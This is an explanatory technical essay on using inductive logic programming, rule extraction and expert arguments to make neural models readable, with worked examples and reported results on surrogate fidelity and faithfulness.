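# Overseeing neural models with learned rules and expert arguments

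## What would it mean to oversee a neural model with rules and arguments?

People responsible for what a neural model does can use statements they can read, such as rules and reasons, because the model doesn't come with any. Three methods connect machine learning to such statements. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules from examples and background facts. Rule extraction produces rules that imitate a trained neural network. In argument-based machine learning, an expert attaches reasons to some of the training examples, and the learning algorithm has to respect those reasons.

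A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve, and further units do the same with the results. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on the training examples are close to the desired ones. The trained weights are enough to compute every output, but they don't explain the reasons for it. This is a problem even in very small networks. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, trained several to decide claims for an imaginary welfare benefit. One had 64 inputs and a single layer of 12 hidden units, which makes 780 weights. The correct decision depended partly on the claimant's sex, because men and women had different pension ages. Yet a person reading the raw weights could not have seen that sex mattered more than some of the inputs that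 Bench-Capon had filled with noise.

### Predicates, rules, logic programs and arguments

A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of given things: enjoys_lego(alice) is true if Alice enjoys Lego. A rule is a statement that if certain conditions hold of an input, a certain output follows. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, use the example of predicting who is happy from people's jobs and hobbies. Their rule, with the conclusion written first as logic programmers do, is:

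`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

In words, anyone who is a Lego builder and enjoys Lego is happy. The comma means "and". Because A is a variable, the rule also covers people who were not among the examples. Cropper and Dumančić note that training a neural network on the same data would instead produce a table of numbers that weight the features.

A logic program is a set of rules, which may contain variables, from which a computer can derive conclusions. Two rules, adapted here from Cropper and Dumančić, are enough to define the last item of a list:

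`last(List,Item) :- head(List,Item), tail(List,Rest), empty(Rest).`
`last(List,Item) :- tail(List,Rest), last(Rest,Item).`

If a list has only one item, that item is the last. Otherwise, the last item of the list is the last item of what remains after the first item is removed. Because the second rule defines "last" in terms of itself, the program works for lists of any length, unlike a fixed table of attributes.

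An argument is a claim about a case together with the reasons given for it. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, give the example of a bank manager who explains that Mrs Brown received credit because she is rich. The manager is not claiming that every rich applicant gets credit. Arguments are therefore easier to collect than rules, since an expert need only say what mattered in the case at hand, and legal decisions often come with a brief justification. The distinction between arguments and rules is not sharp, though. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024), a review of the field, includes systems in which a rule learner produces if-then arguments.

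Specialists and programmers once wrote the rules of expert systems by hand. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, named transparency as a mark of these programs, alongside utility and high performance. MYCIN, a medical program for infections, held 450 rules. Writing rules was slow work. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, said that one such knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, once people had found and corrected the errors. In 1988 Gallant described a way round this labour, which was to train a neural network on examples and use it as the expert system's knowledge base, but this sacrificed transparency. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared a trained network to the comment in which Fermat announced a wonderful discovery about his last theorem without saying what it was. By then researchers were already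 trying to extract rules from trained networks. Towell and Shavlik cite a method by Saito and Nakano from 1988 and another by Fu from 1991, the year Stephen Muggleton founded inductive logic programming (ILP) as a field. By 1995 there were enough extraction techniques for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to review them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*.

### Distilling, checking and constraining

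An overseer might use rules and arguments to distil a model into something readable, to check it against stated conditions, and to constrain what it learns or does.

Distilling a neural model produces a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate it. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 132 methods for doing this. A good surrogate could show an overseer which kinds of input the network gets wrong, which correct outputs it reaches for reasons nobody would defend, and where two networks trained for the same task differ.

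Checking a model starts with the conditions people already expect it to follow. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) build test sets that each target one condition. To test for pension age, they generate claimants who meet every other requirement and vary only in age and sex, so a model can score well only if it has learned the age condition. They liken this to unit testing, in which programmers test one component of a program on cases with known answers. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, but someone must be able to state the conditions. It also tests only a sample of cases, whereas formal verification would prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set.

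Constraining acts on the model itself. Ciatto and colleagues list 117 methods that feed symbolic knowledge into a network or push its outputs into line with that knowledge. In their example, a bank's policy guarantees loans to members of a certain minority whose income is above a certain level, and the network's outputs should respect the policy, "or at least minimise violations". A method that only makes violations rarer is of little use to an overseer who needs a guarantee. Experts' arguments can also constrain learning, by ruling out hypotheses that fit the examples for reasons the expert would reject. For example, if an expert says Mrs Brown got credit because she is rich, that rules out a rule that explains her loan by her blond hair.

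### Explaining a network or replacing it

A rule set that imitates a network can also replace it. Ciatto and colleagues use "interpretable replacement" and "surrogate model" interchangeably, but the distinction matters for oversight. A surrogate runs alongside the network, which still makes the decisions, so an overseer who relies on the rules will be misled wherever the two differ. When a rule model replaces the network, the overseer only has to judge whether the rules produce good decisions.

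Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for replacing black box models instead of explaining them. An explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary, and any other explanation misleads people in some cases. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts about equally well. In a project on failures of New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set, and that reading the results and then repairing the data brought larger gains.

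Ciatto and colleagues begin from the contrary premise, that the better a model performs, the less interpretable it tends to be. Much of the disagreement depends on the kind of data. Rudin's evidence concerns tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin grants that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but holds that some interpretability can be built into those models too. So replacement looks like a serious option for parole or credit, and a much more distant one where the input is raw pixels. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) also caution, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be tested. Researchers had considered attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words over others, inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on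 this.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Suppose a bank's network decides 100 credit applications and gets 90 right. Its accuracy, the share of inputs it answers correctly, is 90%. An analyst writes a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network, with a single rule, "approve if the applicant pays regularly, otherwise refuse". The surrogate gives the same output as the network on 95 of the 100 applications. Its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network, is therefore 95% on applications like these. Its accuracy could range from 85%, if the network was right in all five disagreements, to 95%, if the network was wrong in all five.

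Suppose that the network's output depends on the applicant's postcode, and that people in certain postcodes in this town happen to pay regularly. The rule then has high fidelity but poor faithfulness. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. We can't detect this problem from either percentage, but it can show up when a regular payer moves to another postcode, because the network's output may change while the rule's prediction stays the same.

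Something close to this happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can predict the scores from race even if COMPAS never uses it. The surrogate therefore could not settle whether COMPAS uses race.

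People often treat agreement as evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this habit to an unstated assumption in the literature that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The assumption is useful in one direction, because a surrogate that keeps giving different answers from the network cannot be a faithful account of it. But the bank example shows that two models can make the same predictions and reason differently. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) makes a similar point about tests of the explanations that language models write for their own answers. These tests compare outputs with other outputs, so they measure self-consistency and don't examine the weights and circuits. The same objection applies to rules fitted only to outputs.

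Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs than whether it is perfectly faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a single counterexample will always disprove a claim of perfect faithfulness. They are stricter about plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation. A judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of a risk score may be worse off than one who reads none. This danger is high with readable rules, because they are meant to be easy to follow.

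### A benefit with known rules

With real decisions it is usually impossible to say whether a model has found the right conditions, because nobody has a complete list of them. Bench-Capon got round this by inventing the list. The fictional benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital, and a claimant must meet six conditions:

1. The claimant has reached pension age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
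2. The claimant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The claimant's capital does not exceed £3,000.
6. The hospital lies within a set distance if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon chose conditions that differ in form. The spouse condition is a yes or no, and the capital condition is a threshold on a number. The contribution condition is an M-of-N rule, which applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold, here four of five. In the age and distance conditions, the effect of one attribute depends on another. The claimant's sex matters only between ages 60 and 65, and a distance that qualifies one claimant disqualifies another. The six conditions use 12 attributes of the claimant. Each record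 also contains 52 irrelevant attributes, so a learning program receives 64 inputs with no indication of which to use.

One version of the data has 2,400 cases. Half meet all six conditions. The other 1,200 fall into six groups of 200, each designed to fail a different condition, with the other conditions set at random. Ineligible claimants therefore tend to fail several conditions at once, so a model can reject their claims correctly after learning only some of the conditions. Bench-Capon calculated the accuracy of a model that knows four conditions and treats the other two as always met, assuming that each randomly set condition fails half the time. The model rejects all 800 cases designed to fail one of its four conditions. Of the 400 designed to fail one of the other two, each known condition rules out half of those remaining, leaving 200, 100, 50 and finally 25. The model wrongly accepts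 those 25, which gives it an accuracy of 98.95% over the 2,400 cases.

The same arithmetic applies to fewer conditions, and to another version of the data that Bench-Capon made, in which every ineligible claimant fails exactly one condition.

| Conditions the model knows | Accuracy when ineligible claimants may fail several | Accuracy when they fail exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
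| 2 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 98.95% | 83.3% |

These figures are calculated, not test results, and the even odds are a simplification. Steging and colleagues report that an ineligible case in the first version fails 4.1 conditions on average, compared with 3.5 under even odds, so the shortcut may be even easier. Networks do take this shortcut. Those that Bench-Capon trained on the first version scored about 99% while largely or entirely ignoring the age and distance conditions.

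The two accuracy columns are for the same models, and only the mix of cases differs. An overseer who knew the six conditions could build the harder cases and discover that a third of the conditions were missing. Without that knowledge, a score of 98.95% would give the overseer no reason to suspect a problem. Bench-Capon thought real claims would probably resemble the harder cases, because people with no chance of getting a benefit seldom apply for it, but added that this assumes claimants have some understanding of the conditions.

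## How does inductive logic programming learn rules, and can it approximate a trained network?

Bench-Capon could tell that the networks had missed two conditions only because all six had been written down beforehand. When no such list exists, ILP can produce a candidate list from labelled cases, and a trained network can supply the labels.

### The learning task

An ILP system starts from background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. It searches for a hypothesis H, a logic program that together with B entails every positive example and no negative one:

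B ∧ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺

B ∧ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

The symbol ⊨ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) adds that B alone must not entail the positive examples, since there would then be nothing to learn.

Suppose an office uses a neural network to flag expense reports for review. The network flags report r1, which Ana edited and signed, and report r2, which Bo edited and signed. It does not flag r3, which Ana edited and Bo signed. The background knowledge consists of six facts:

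`edits(r1,ana). signs(r1,ana).`
`edits(r2,bo). signs(r2,bo).`
`edits(r3,ana). signs(r3,bo).`

The positive examples are flagged(r1) and flagged(r2), and the negative example is flagged(r3). Most ILP systems treat any fact missing from B as false, so B need not state that Bo didn't edit r1. One rule meets both requirements:

`flagged(R) :- edits(R,P), signs(R,P).`

In words, the network flags any report that the same person edited and signed. The variable P occurs twice, so one person has to fill both roles. Ana does so for r1 and Bo for r2, but nobody does for r3.

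A learner without variables would work from a table with columns such as "edited by Ana" and "signed by Bo". It would need a separate rule for each person to express the same pattern. An office of 50 people would need 50 rules, each learned from its own examples, and none would apply to someone who joined later.

Three examples don't settle the matter, however. This program fits them equally well:

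`flagged(R) :- edits(R,bo).`
`flagged(R) :- signs(R,ana).`

The two programs give different results for a report that Bo edited and Ana signed, but the office has no such report. An ILP system may choose the single rule because it is shorter. The user can also exclude the alternative through the language bias, which restricts the predicates, variables and names a hypothesis may contain. Here, the user could forbid people's names.

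The language bias also determines the size of the search space. With 50 employees, allowing names creates 100 possible conditions, 50 for editing and 50 for signing. These conditions can form 5,051 rules with at most two conditions each, and about 12.8 million programs of two such rules. Cropper and Dumančić call choosing a suitable language bias a major challenge. The search may not finish if the bias is too loose, but a bias that is too tight may exclude the right program.

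### How the search works

ILP systems avoid testing most hypotheses by ordering them from general to specific. Removing a condition from a rule or adding a rule to a program never reduces the number of cases the program covers, and adding a condition to a rule never increases it.

Popper, a system from 2021, uses this order to learn from its failures. As Cropper, Dumančić, Evans and Muggleton describe it in a review of a decade of ILP research, Popper repeats three steps: it generates a hypothesis, tests it on the examples and, if it fails, derives constraints on what to generate next. Suppose it tries this rule:

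`flagged(R) :- edits(R,P).`

The rule covers every report that anyone edited, including the negative example r3. Every generalisation of the rule also covers r3, so Popper can discard them all without testing them. These include the rule that flags everything and every program that contains the failed rule alongside others.

Now suppose it tries a rule with a name in it:

`flagged(R) :- signs(R,ana).`

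This rule avoids r3 but misses the positive example r2. Adding conditions cannot make it cover r2, so Popper can discard every specialisation, such as the rule for reports that Ana both edited and signed. It has to keep the programs that add a second rule, because that rule might cover r2. Neither kind of pruning removes a correct program.

Aleph, an older system that many of the studies below use, builds a program one rule at a time. It picks a positive example, say r1, and constructs the most specific rule that covers it within the language bias. If the bias forbids names, this is the rule with both conditions, edits(R,P) and signs(R,P). Aleph then looks for a more general rule that keeps only some of the conditions. Dropping either one would make the rule cover r3, so Aleph keeps both. It then sets aside the positive examples that the rule covers. In this example none are left, so it stops.

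ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) uses a general-purpose logic solver for most of its search. One version first lists every rule that the language bias allows, then uses the solver to find the best subset. If that subset fails on an example, ILASP identifies the cause, adds a constraint and runs the solver again. The full list of rules can be enormous, and Popper doesn't need it. But ILASP can learn preferences as well as yes-or-no conclusions, and the recipe experiments below depend on this.

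Evans and Grefenstette introduced differentiable ILP in 2018. It replaces true and false with numbers between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can adjust the weight of each candidate rule. According to Zhang and colleagues, it can handle errors in the data that cause ordinary ILP to fail. But the user must supply templates for the rules and a fixed set of background predicates, as Phua (2026) notes in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*.

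The formal task requires a hypothesis to fit every example, so one error in the data can make the task unsolvable. If the records wrongly list a fourth report, which Ana edited and signed, as a negative example, then it has the same description as r1 but the opposite label, and no hypothesis fits both. Most systems therefore search for a hypothesis that covers as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. ILASP adds a penalty for each example that a program gets wrong and minimises the sum of the penalties and the program's length.

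### Recursion and predicate invention

Suppose the network instead flags a report whenever its editor stands anywhere above its signer in the chain of command. If the background knowledge records only who manages whom, the learner also has to find a definition of "above":

`above(A,B) :- manages(A,B).`
`above(A,B) :- manages(A,C), above(C,B).`

The second rule is recursive, like the rule for the last item of a list. Without recursion, the program would need a separate rule for each possible number of managers between editor and signer. Aleph and similar systems have trouble learning recursive rules because they learn one rule at a time and so need suitable examples of both the direct case and the recursive one. Popper, ILASP and other recent systems can learn recursive programs, sometimes from very few examples.

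The predicate "above" was not in the background knowledge, so the learner also has to invent it. Predicate invention is hard because the system must decide how many arguments the new predicate takes, in what order, and when it is worth having. Aleph doesn't attempt it. Metagol, a system from the 2010s, invents predicates using templates that the user supplies, but gives them names like inv1, so a reader has to work out that inv1 means "above". An invented predicate is only shorthand for a combination of predicates the system already had, so it can make a program shorter and easier to find but cannot introduce a fact that nobody recorded.

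### A network as the source of labels

An ILP system can approximate a network by using it as an oracle, a source of labels for any input. The network labels a set of inputs, and the system learns a program from them. This requires neither the network's weights nor its training data. It also removes some of the difficulty with the expense reports. The office had no report that Bo edited and Ana signed, but an analyst can make one up and check whether the network flags it. The labels can't be wrong, because the program is meant to reproduce the network's outputs, including its mistakes.

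Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, tried this with people's taste in food. They took the 100 most popular recipes from an Italian cooking website and surveyed 54 people. Each person sorted 21 recipes in three overlapping batches of ten, which gave 210 pairs per person. If the batches contradicted each other on a pair, the researchers labelled it uncertain. They then trained one network per person to classify a pair of recipes as "prefers the first", "prefers the second" or "uncertain". Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the networks averaged 82.7% accuracy on held-out pairs. The ILP experiments cover the ten people with the most accurate networks.

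ILASP's surrogates for these networks consist of weak constraints. A weak constraint doesn't forbid anything. It assigns a cost, at a stated level of priority, to whatever meets its conditions, and the recipe with the lower cost wins. Two of the constraints in an example that Fossemò and colleagues give are:

`:~ value(stewing,V).[V@4,V]`
`:~ value(meat,V).[-V@2,V]`

The first adds a cost equal to the importance of stewing in the recipe, at priority level 4. The second subtracts the importance of meat, at level 2, so meat counts in a recipe's favour. The program compares costs at higher levels first and uses lower levels only to break ties. For example, a fried dish with a little meat beats a stew with a lot of meat, because only the stew has a cost at level 4 and the program doesn't need to compare them on meat. If two recipes have equal costs at every level, the program outputs "uncertain".

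Fossemò and colleagues define an explanation as a sufficiently simple program whose error is close to the lowest that any program in the permitted class achieves. This definition sets no minimum for fidelity, so if every permitted program imitates the network badly, the best of them still counts as an explanation.

### One program for the whole network

In the global experiments, ILASP learned one program per network from 45, 105 or 190 random pairs of recipes, and the researchers measured fidelity on 105 other pairs. They also tried to shorten the search with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces numerical features with weighted sums of them, called components, ordered so that the first few capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. ILASP receives either the original features with the largest weights in the leading components (the "indirect" version) or the components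 themselves (the "direct" version). The table gives averages over the ten networks.

| Input to ILASP | Training pairs | Fidelity | Running time | Weak constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 45 | 66.6% | 72 seconds | 3.5 |
| All features | 105 | 71.6% | 1.7 hours | 5.0 |
| All features | 190 | 65.0% | 6.2 hours | 5.0 |
| Indirect PCA, 8 components | 45 | 68.2% | 64 seconds | 3.8 |
| Indirect PCA, 8 components | 105 | 73.7% | 16 minutes | 4.9 |
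| Indirect PCA, 8 components | 190 | 65.8% | 1.9 hours | 5.0 |
| Direct PCA, 10 components | 45 | 70.2% | 5 seconds | 1.6 |
| Direct PCA, 10 components | 105 | 72.4% | 13 seconds | 1.6 |
| Direct PCA, 10 components | 190 | 69.3% | 25 seconds | 1.8 |

The programs are short enough to read, but even the best disagree with the network on more than a quarter of pairs. The 70% figure is also hard to judge because Fossemò and colleagues don't report how a surrogate would score if it always gave the network's most frequent answer. Recall, the share of each label's cases that the surrogate finds, is between 35% and 49%. If these figures are averages over the three labels, a surrogate that always gave the same answer would score 33%.

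More data did not reliably improve fidelity, which fell when the training set grew from 105 to 190 pairs. The researchers attributed the drop to the smaller set happening to resemble the network's own training data more closely. They suspect that the network behaves less consistently on unfamiliar pairs.

In the direct version, PCA cut the running time from six hours to under half a minute, but the learned rules are about components rather than individual features. Each component mixes every feature of a recipe, so the researchers translate it into the few features that weigh most in it before anyone reads the result. The fidelity score applies to the rules over components, not to the translation that people read. The indirect version keeps familiar features, but it selects them by how they vary across recipes, and these may not be the features the network uses. Its running time also still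 grows exponentially, though at a slower rate.

Fossemò and colleagues also checked the learned programs against the survey, in which people had rated ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10. They kept each program's features, replaced its weights and priorities with ones derived from the person's ratings, and counted how often the two versions gave the same answer. The two versions agreed on 61% to 71% of pairs with indirect PCA and on 50% to 64% with direct PCA. The check measures fit to the person's taste, so a low score could come from errors in the network as much as from errors in the surrogate.

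Another experiment bears on Rudin's proposal to replace black boxes instead of explaining them. ILASP learned directly from people's choices, without any network. With indirect PCA, its programs were right on 77.5% of held-out pairs, and the computation took about 43 hours. The networks averaged 82.7% across all 54 people, and the ten people in this experiment had the best networks, so replacing the network would lower accuracy by at least five percentage points. Still, these programs matched people's choices more often than the surrogates matched the networks. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different pairs, but for anyone who mainly wants a readable account of what people like, learning from the network instead of directly from people's choices had no benefit here.

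### One program for each decision

A surrogate could instead explain a single answer. For each of 100 pairs of recipes, Fossemò and colleagues created similar pairs by adding random noise to the recipes' features, had the network label them, and let ILASP learn a program that gave more weight to the closer ones. They then tested whether the program reproduced the network's answer on the original pair. These are the results with 105 similar pairs and indirect PCA:

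| Size of the noise (standard deviation) | Fidelity | Running time per decision | Weak constraints | Agreement with survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 16 minutes | 2.6 | 62.0% |
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 3 minutes | 1.4 | 64.1% |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 4 seconds | 1.1 | 58.8% |
| 0.001 | 98.1% | 4 seconds | 1.0 | 58.1% |

The 98% is weak evidence that ILASP has found what the network relies on. When the noise is tiny, the network can give more than 90% of the similar pairs the same label. Suppose it prefers a lasagne to a stew, and the lasagne has more pasta, contains more cheese and takes longer to make. A weak constraint that rewards any one of these three features reproduces all the labels. ILASP returns one such constraint, and there is no way to tell from the examples whether the network relied on the same feature. The falling agreement with the survey is consistent with this, and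 Fossemò and colleagues suspect overfitting at very small noise. They settled on 0.1 as the best compromise.

The fidelity figures also exclude the 5% to 10% of decisions for which ILASP returned an empty program, mostly because nearly all the similar pairs were uncertain. If the same share were empty at the smallest noise level, counting those cases as failures would lower the 98% fidelity to between 88% and 93%.

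Learning local programs also takes a long time when an overseer needs many of them. With 190 similar pairs and noise of 0.1, each decision took about 400 seconds to explain. Explaining 105 decisions this way would take nearly 12 hours, compared with less than two hours for a single global program.

### Earlier surrogates for images and molecules

ILP needs facts, which a recipe provides as named ingredients, but a photograph is a grid of pixels. Rabold and colleagues worked on this problem from 2018 with LIME-Aleph. It builds on LIME, which explains one prediction by varying the input and fitting a simple linear model to the results. LIME-Aleph replaces the linear model with rules learned by Aleph, so its explanations can include relations. For a picture of a tower, a linear model can show that the windows mattered, but not that they mattered because they stood one above another.

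Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, then took their facts from inside the network. They generated pictures of faces, half of them normal and half with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places, and trained three image networks to tell the two apart. For each facial part they trained a small detector on a layer of the network's activations, the numbers that its units output. The detectors' results became facts about which parts a picture contains and which lies above or to the left of which. Aleph learned from 100 pictures, and for one network it produced this rule:

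`face(F) :- contains(F,A), isa(A,nose), contains(F,B), isa(B,mouth), top_of(A,B), contains(F,C), top_of(C,A).`

Under this rule, a picture shows a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and something else above the nose. The rules' fidelity to the three networks ranged from 99.05% to 99.75%.

These figures depend heavily on the dataset. Each network was more than 99% accurate, so a correct rule for the pictures, written without looking at the networks, would also have reached over 99% fidelity. The learned rule is only correct because the scrambled pictures rearrange the same four parts. If the nose is above the mouth and something is above the nose, the eyes must be in the right places. The rule would also accept a face with one eye missing, and the experiment does not test what the networks would do with one. The detectors show that the activations contain information about where the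 nose is, but not that the network uses it. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that their chosen concepts may not match the features behind the decision.

Molecules suit ILP better, because atoms and bonds are already objects and relations. *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a surrogate for a network that predicted whether compounds slow the growth of cancer cells. The surrogate was also a network, but each of its units stood for a readable relational condition. These conditions were built from nearly 100 chemical relations, such as the presence of an amide group or connected rings. Averaged over ten datasets, the surrogate agreed with the original network 81% of the time, against 66% for always giving the most frequent answer. Always giving that answer did better on two of the ten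 datasets. In one of those two, the original network gave the same answer for every compound, and the surrogate still disagreed with it 10% of the time.

### What the predicates leave out

Suppose the office's network flags reports filed after midnight, and r1 and r2 happened to be late while r3 was not. The background knowledge doesn't include filing times, so ILP will still return the rule about editing and signing, because that is the best program it can build from the predicates it has. More computing time would not change this. ILP can use filing times only if someone thinks to add a predicate such as late(R). An even shorter rule then becomes available, and a report that Ana edited and signed at noon would show which of the two rules is right.

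The recipe experiments have such a gap. The networks received 36 classes of ingredient, but ILASP received only 12 broader groups because it could not handle more in reasonable time. One of those groups is meat, which covers beef, chicken, pork, rabbit, sheep and turkey. The network can learn that someone loves chicken and hates rabbit, but a program that refers only to "meat" can't express this. This difference probably explains some of the missing fidelity.

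A predicate can also be present but mean something slightly different from what its name suggests. Srinivasan and colleagues tested their surrogate on illegal positions in a chess endgame, where they knew acceptable explanations in advance. It matched the target's answers perfectly, but about 10% of its explanations were wrong, in 19 different ways. Many of these came from the background knowledge, which counted a row of the board as adjacent to itself. The surrogate's conditions therefore sometimes required two rows to be equal where the correct explanation required them to be adjacent.

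Ross Quinlan ran into this problem in 1979, in an early study of learning from chess positions. He chose 25 properties to describe each position and concluded that they were probably the wrong ones. He thought a chess expert would choose better: "If the expert does his job well the induction problem is simplified". For an overseer, this means that much of the interpretive work takes place before the learning starts. Whoever chooses the predicates also needs some idea of what the network might be responding to, which is what the overseer was hoping to find out.

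### Getting predicates from a language model

*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to propose predicates. The model receives five positive examples, two negative examples and the existing predicates, and writes definitions of new ones. A Prolog interpreter, which runs logic programs, checks that each definition works and evaluates it on sample cases. The language model receives the results for positive and negative cases side by side and can revise its proposal, for up to three rounds. Aleph then learns rules with the expanded set of predicates.

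The test used nine types of poker hand. To keep the language models from recalling the rules of poker, Yu and colleagues disguised each hand as a train, with cards as carriages, suits as shapes and ranks as load numbers. They counted a trial as a success only if the system found the correct rule. On its own, Aleph learned none of the nine concepts when it could refer to cards only as members of a hand. With predicates from a language model, it succeeded in 58% of trials, averaged over seven models. The average was 73% when the models reviewed their own proposals and 80% when Prolog checked them.

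For example, the concept "one pair" requires two different cards of the same rank, but Aleph had no way to require that the cards be different, so a single card could match itself. The language model defined a predicate has_duplicate_rank that included this requirement, which made the rest of the rule easy to learn. A person could have added the same comparison to the background knowledge in one line, so Aleph's score of zero partly reflects how little background knowledge it had. The predicates for a straight are a stronger result. The model defined the lowest and highest rank in a hand, then required a difference of four and no duplicates. Aleph added its own rule for the straight that runs from ten to ace.

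Reusing earlier inventions also helped the models with later concepts. Without reuse, the success rate fell from 80% to 67%. A descriptive name such as has_duplicate_rank is also far easier to understand than inv1.

All of these predicates combine suits and ranks, which the background knowledge already contained. ADVENT can therefore help when the background knowledge includes the relevant facts but lacks the right concept. It could define "above" using "manages", but it could not discover that filing times matter if nobody recorded them. Yu and colleagues also took their labels from the rules of poker, not from a neural network. A language model may be good at proposing concepts that people find natural but much worse at guessing the odd regularities a network has learned. This experiment could not test for that difference, because the rules it had to recover were written by people.

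### A pretrained rule learner

Phua's Neural Rule Inducer addresses the computation time of the search. It is a neural network that Phua trained on millions of random logical formulas, and it produces rules for a new dataset without further training. It uses statistics about the conditions, such as how often each one holds among positive and negative examples, and not their names. With 512 yes-or-no variables, it takes less than 12 milliseconds. On a diabetes dataset, it produced the rule that a patient has diabetes if blood glucose and age are both above the median.

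The system sacrifices accuracy for this speed. It averaged 69.7% on 14 standard datasets, while the best method that trains on each dataset separately reached 82.7%. Phua also tested whether the system could recover known formulas. It found a logically equivalent rule 99.5% of the time when the formula had a single condition, but only 24.0% of the time when the formula had four alternatives of three conditions each. Its predictions were still 85% to 100% correct across these tests, so for complex formulas it usually returned a readable rule that predicted well but was not equivalent to the original formula.

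The Neural Rule Inducer is also less expressive than ordinary ILP. Its input is a table of yes-or-no columns and its rules contain no variables, so for the expense reports it would need columns such as "edited by Ana" and would again need one rule per employee. Phua leaves relations between objects to future work.

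## How are rules extracted from a network's weights, activations and outputs?

Most of the ILP surrogates described so far learned only from a network's outputs. Rule extraction can also use the network's weights and activations. The extracted rules are usually simpler than logic programs because they contain no variables and test the network's inputs directly, as in "approve if income exceeds £30,000".

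Researchers still sort the methods into three families that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle described in 1995. Decompositional methods generate rules from a network's parameters, pedagogical methods generate them from its behaviour, and eclectic methods combine the two (*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, 2020). A pedagogical method treats the network as an oracle, as ILASP did with the recipe networks. A decompositional method needs access to the network's internals, but it can show what individual units do.

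### From weights to M-of-N rules

Suppose a unit has three inputs, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1. Their weights are 2.3, 2.0 and 1.8, and the unit turns on when the weighted sum exceeds 3. No single input is enough, but even the weakest pair adds up to 3.8. The unit therefore follows an M-of-N rule, turning on exactly when at least two of the three inputs are 1.

If the threshold drops to 2.1, A alone turns the unit on, but B alone or C alone does not. The rule "at least two of three" is now wrong for one of the eight possible inputs, the one where only A is on. Its fidelity is 87.5% if all eight inputs are equally common, but 50% if half of the real cases have A alone. An exact rule is "A, or both B and C".

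Early extraction methods searched for every set of inputs sufficient to turn a unit on. With the threshold at 3, they would return the three rules "A and B", "A and C", and "B and C". Each additional input doubles the number of sets to consider, and the number of rules can grow almost as fast. A unit that needs any 5 of 10 inputs produces 252 rules, and one that needs any 10 of 20 produces 184,756, though each unit can be described by a single M-of-N rule.

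Towell and Shavlik therefore designed a method, MofN, that looks for such rules directly. It has six steps:

1. Group the links into each unit by weight, merging the closest groups until all are at least 0.25 apart.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove the groups that cannot change whether the unit turns on, or that never need to on the training examples.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the first three steps may have changed when units turn on.
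5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, rewrite that rule as M-of-N rules without weights.

In one of their examples, a unit has four links with weights around 1.1 and three with weights around 6.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. One strong link and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, while two strong links reach 12.2 on their own. The weak links never affect whether the unit reaches its threshold, so step 3 removes them and the rule becomes "at least two of the three strong inputs".

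The cutoff in step 1 determines which rule the method extracts from the unit with the threshold of 2.1. At a cutoff of 0.25, B and C form a group with an average weight of 1.9, and A stays separate. The method can then recover the exact rule, "A, or both B and C". At 0.5, all three inputs would form one group with an average weight of 2.03. No single input would then reach the threshold, so the method would return "at least two of three". The coarser grouping gives a shorter rule, but that rule is wrong when only A is true.

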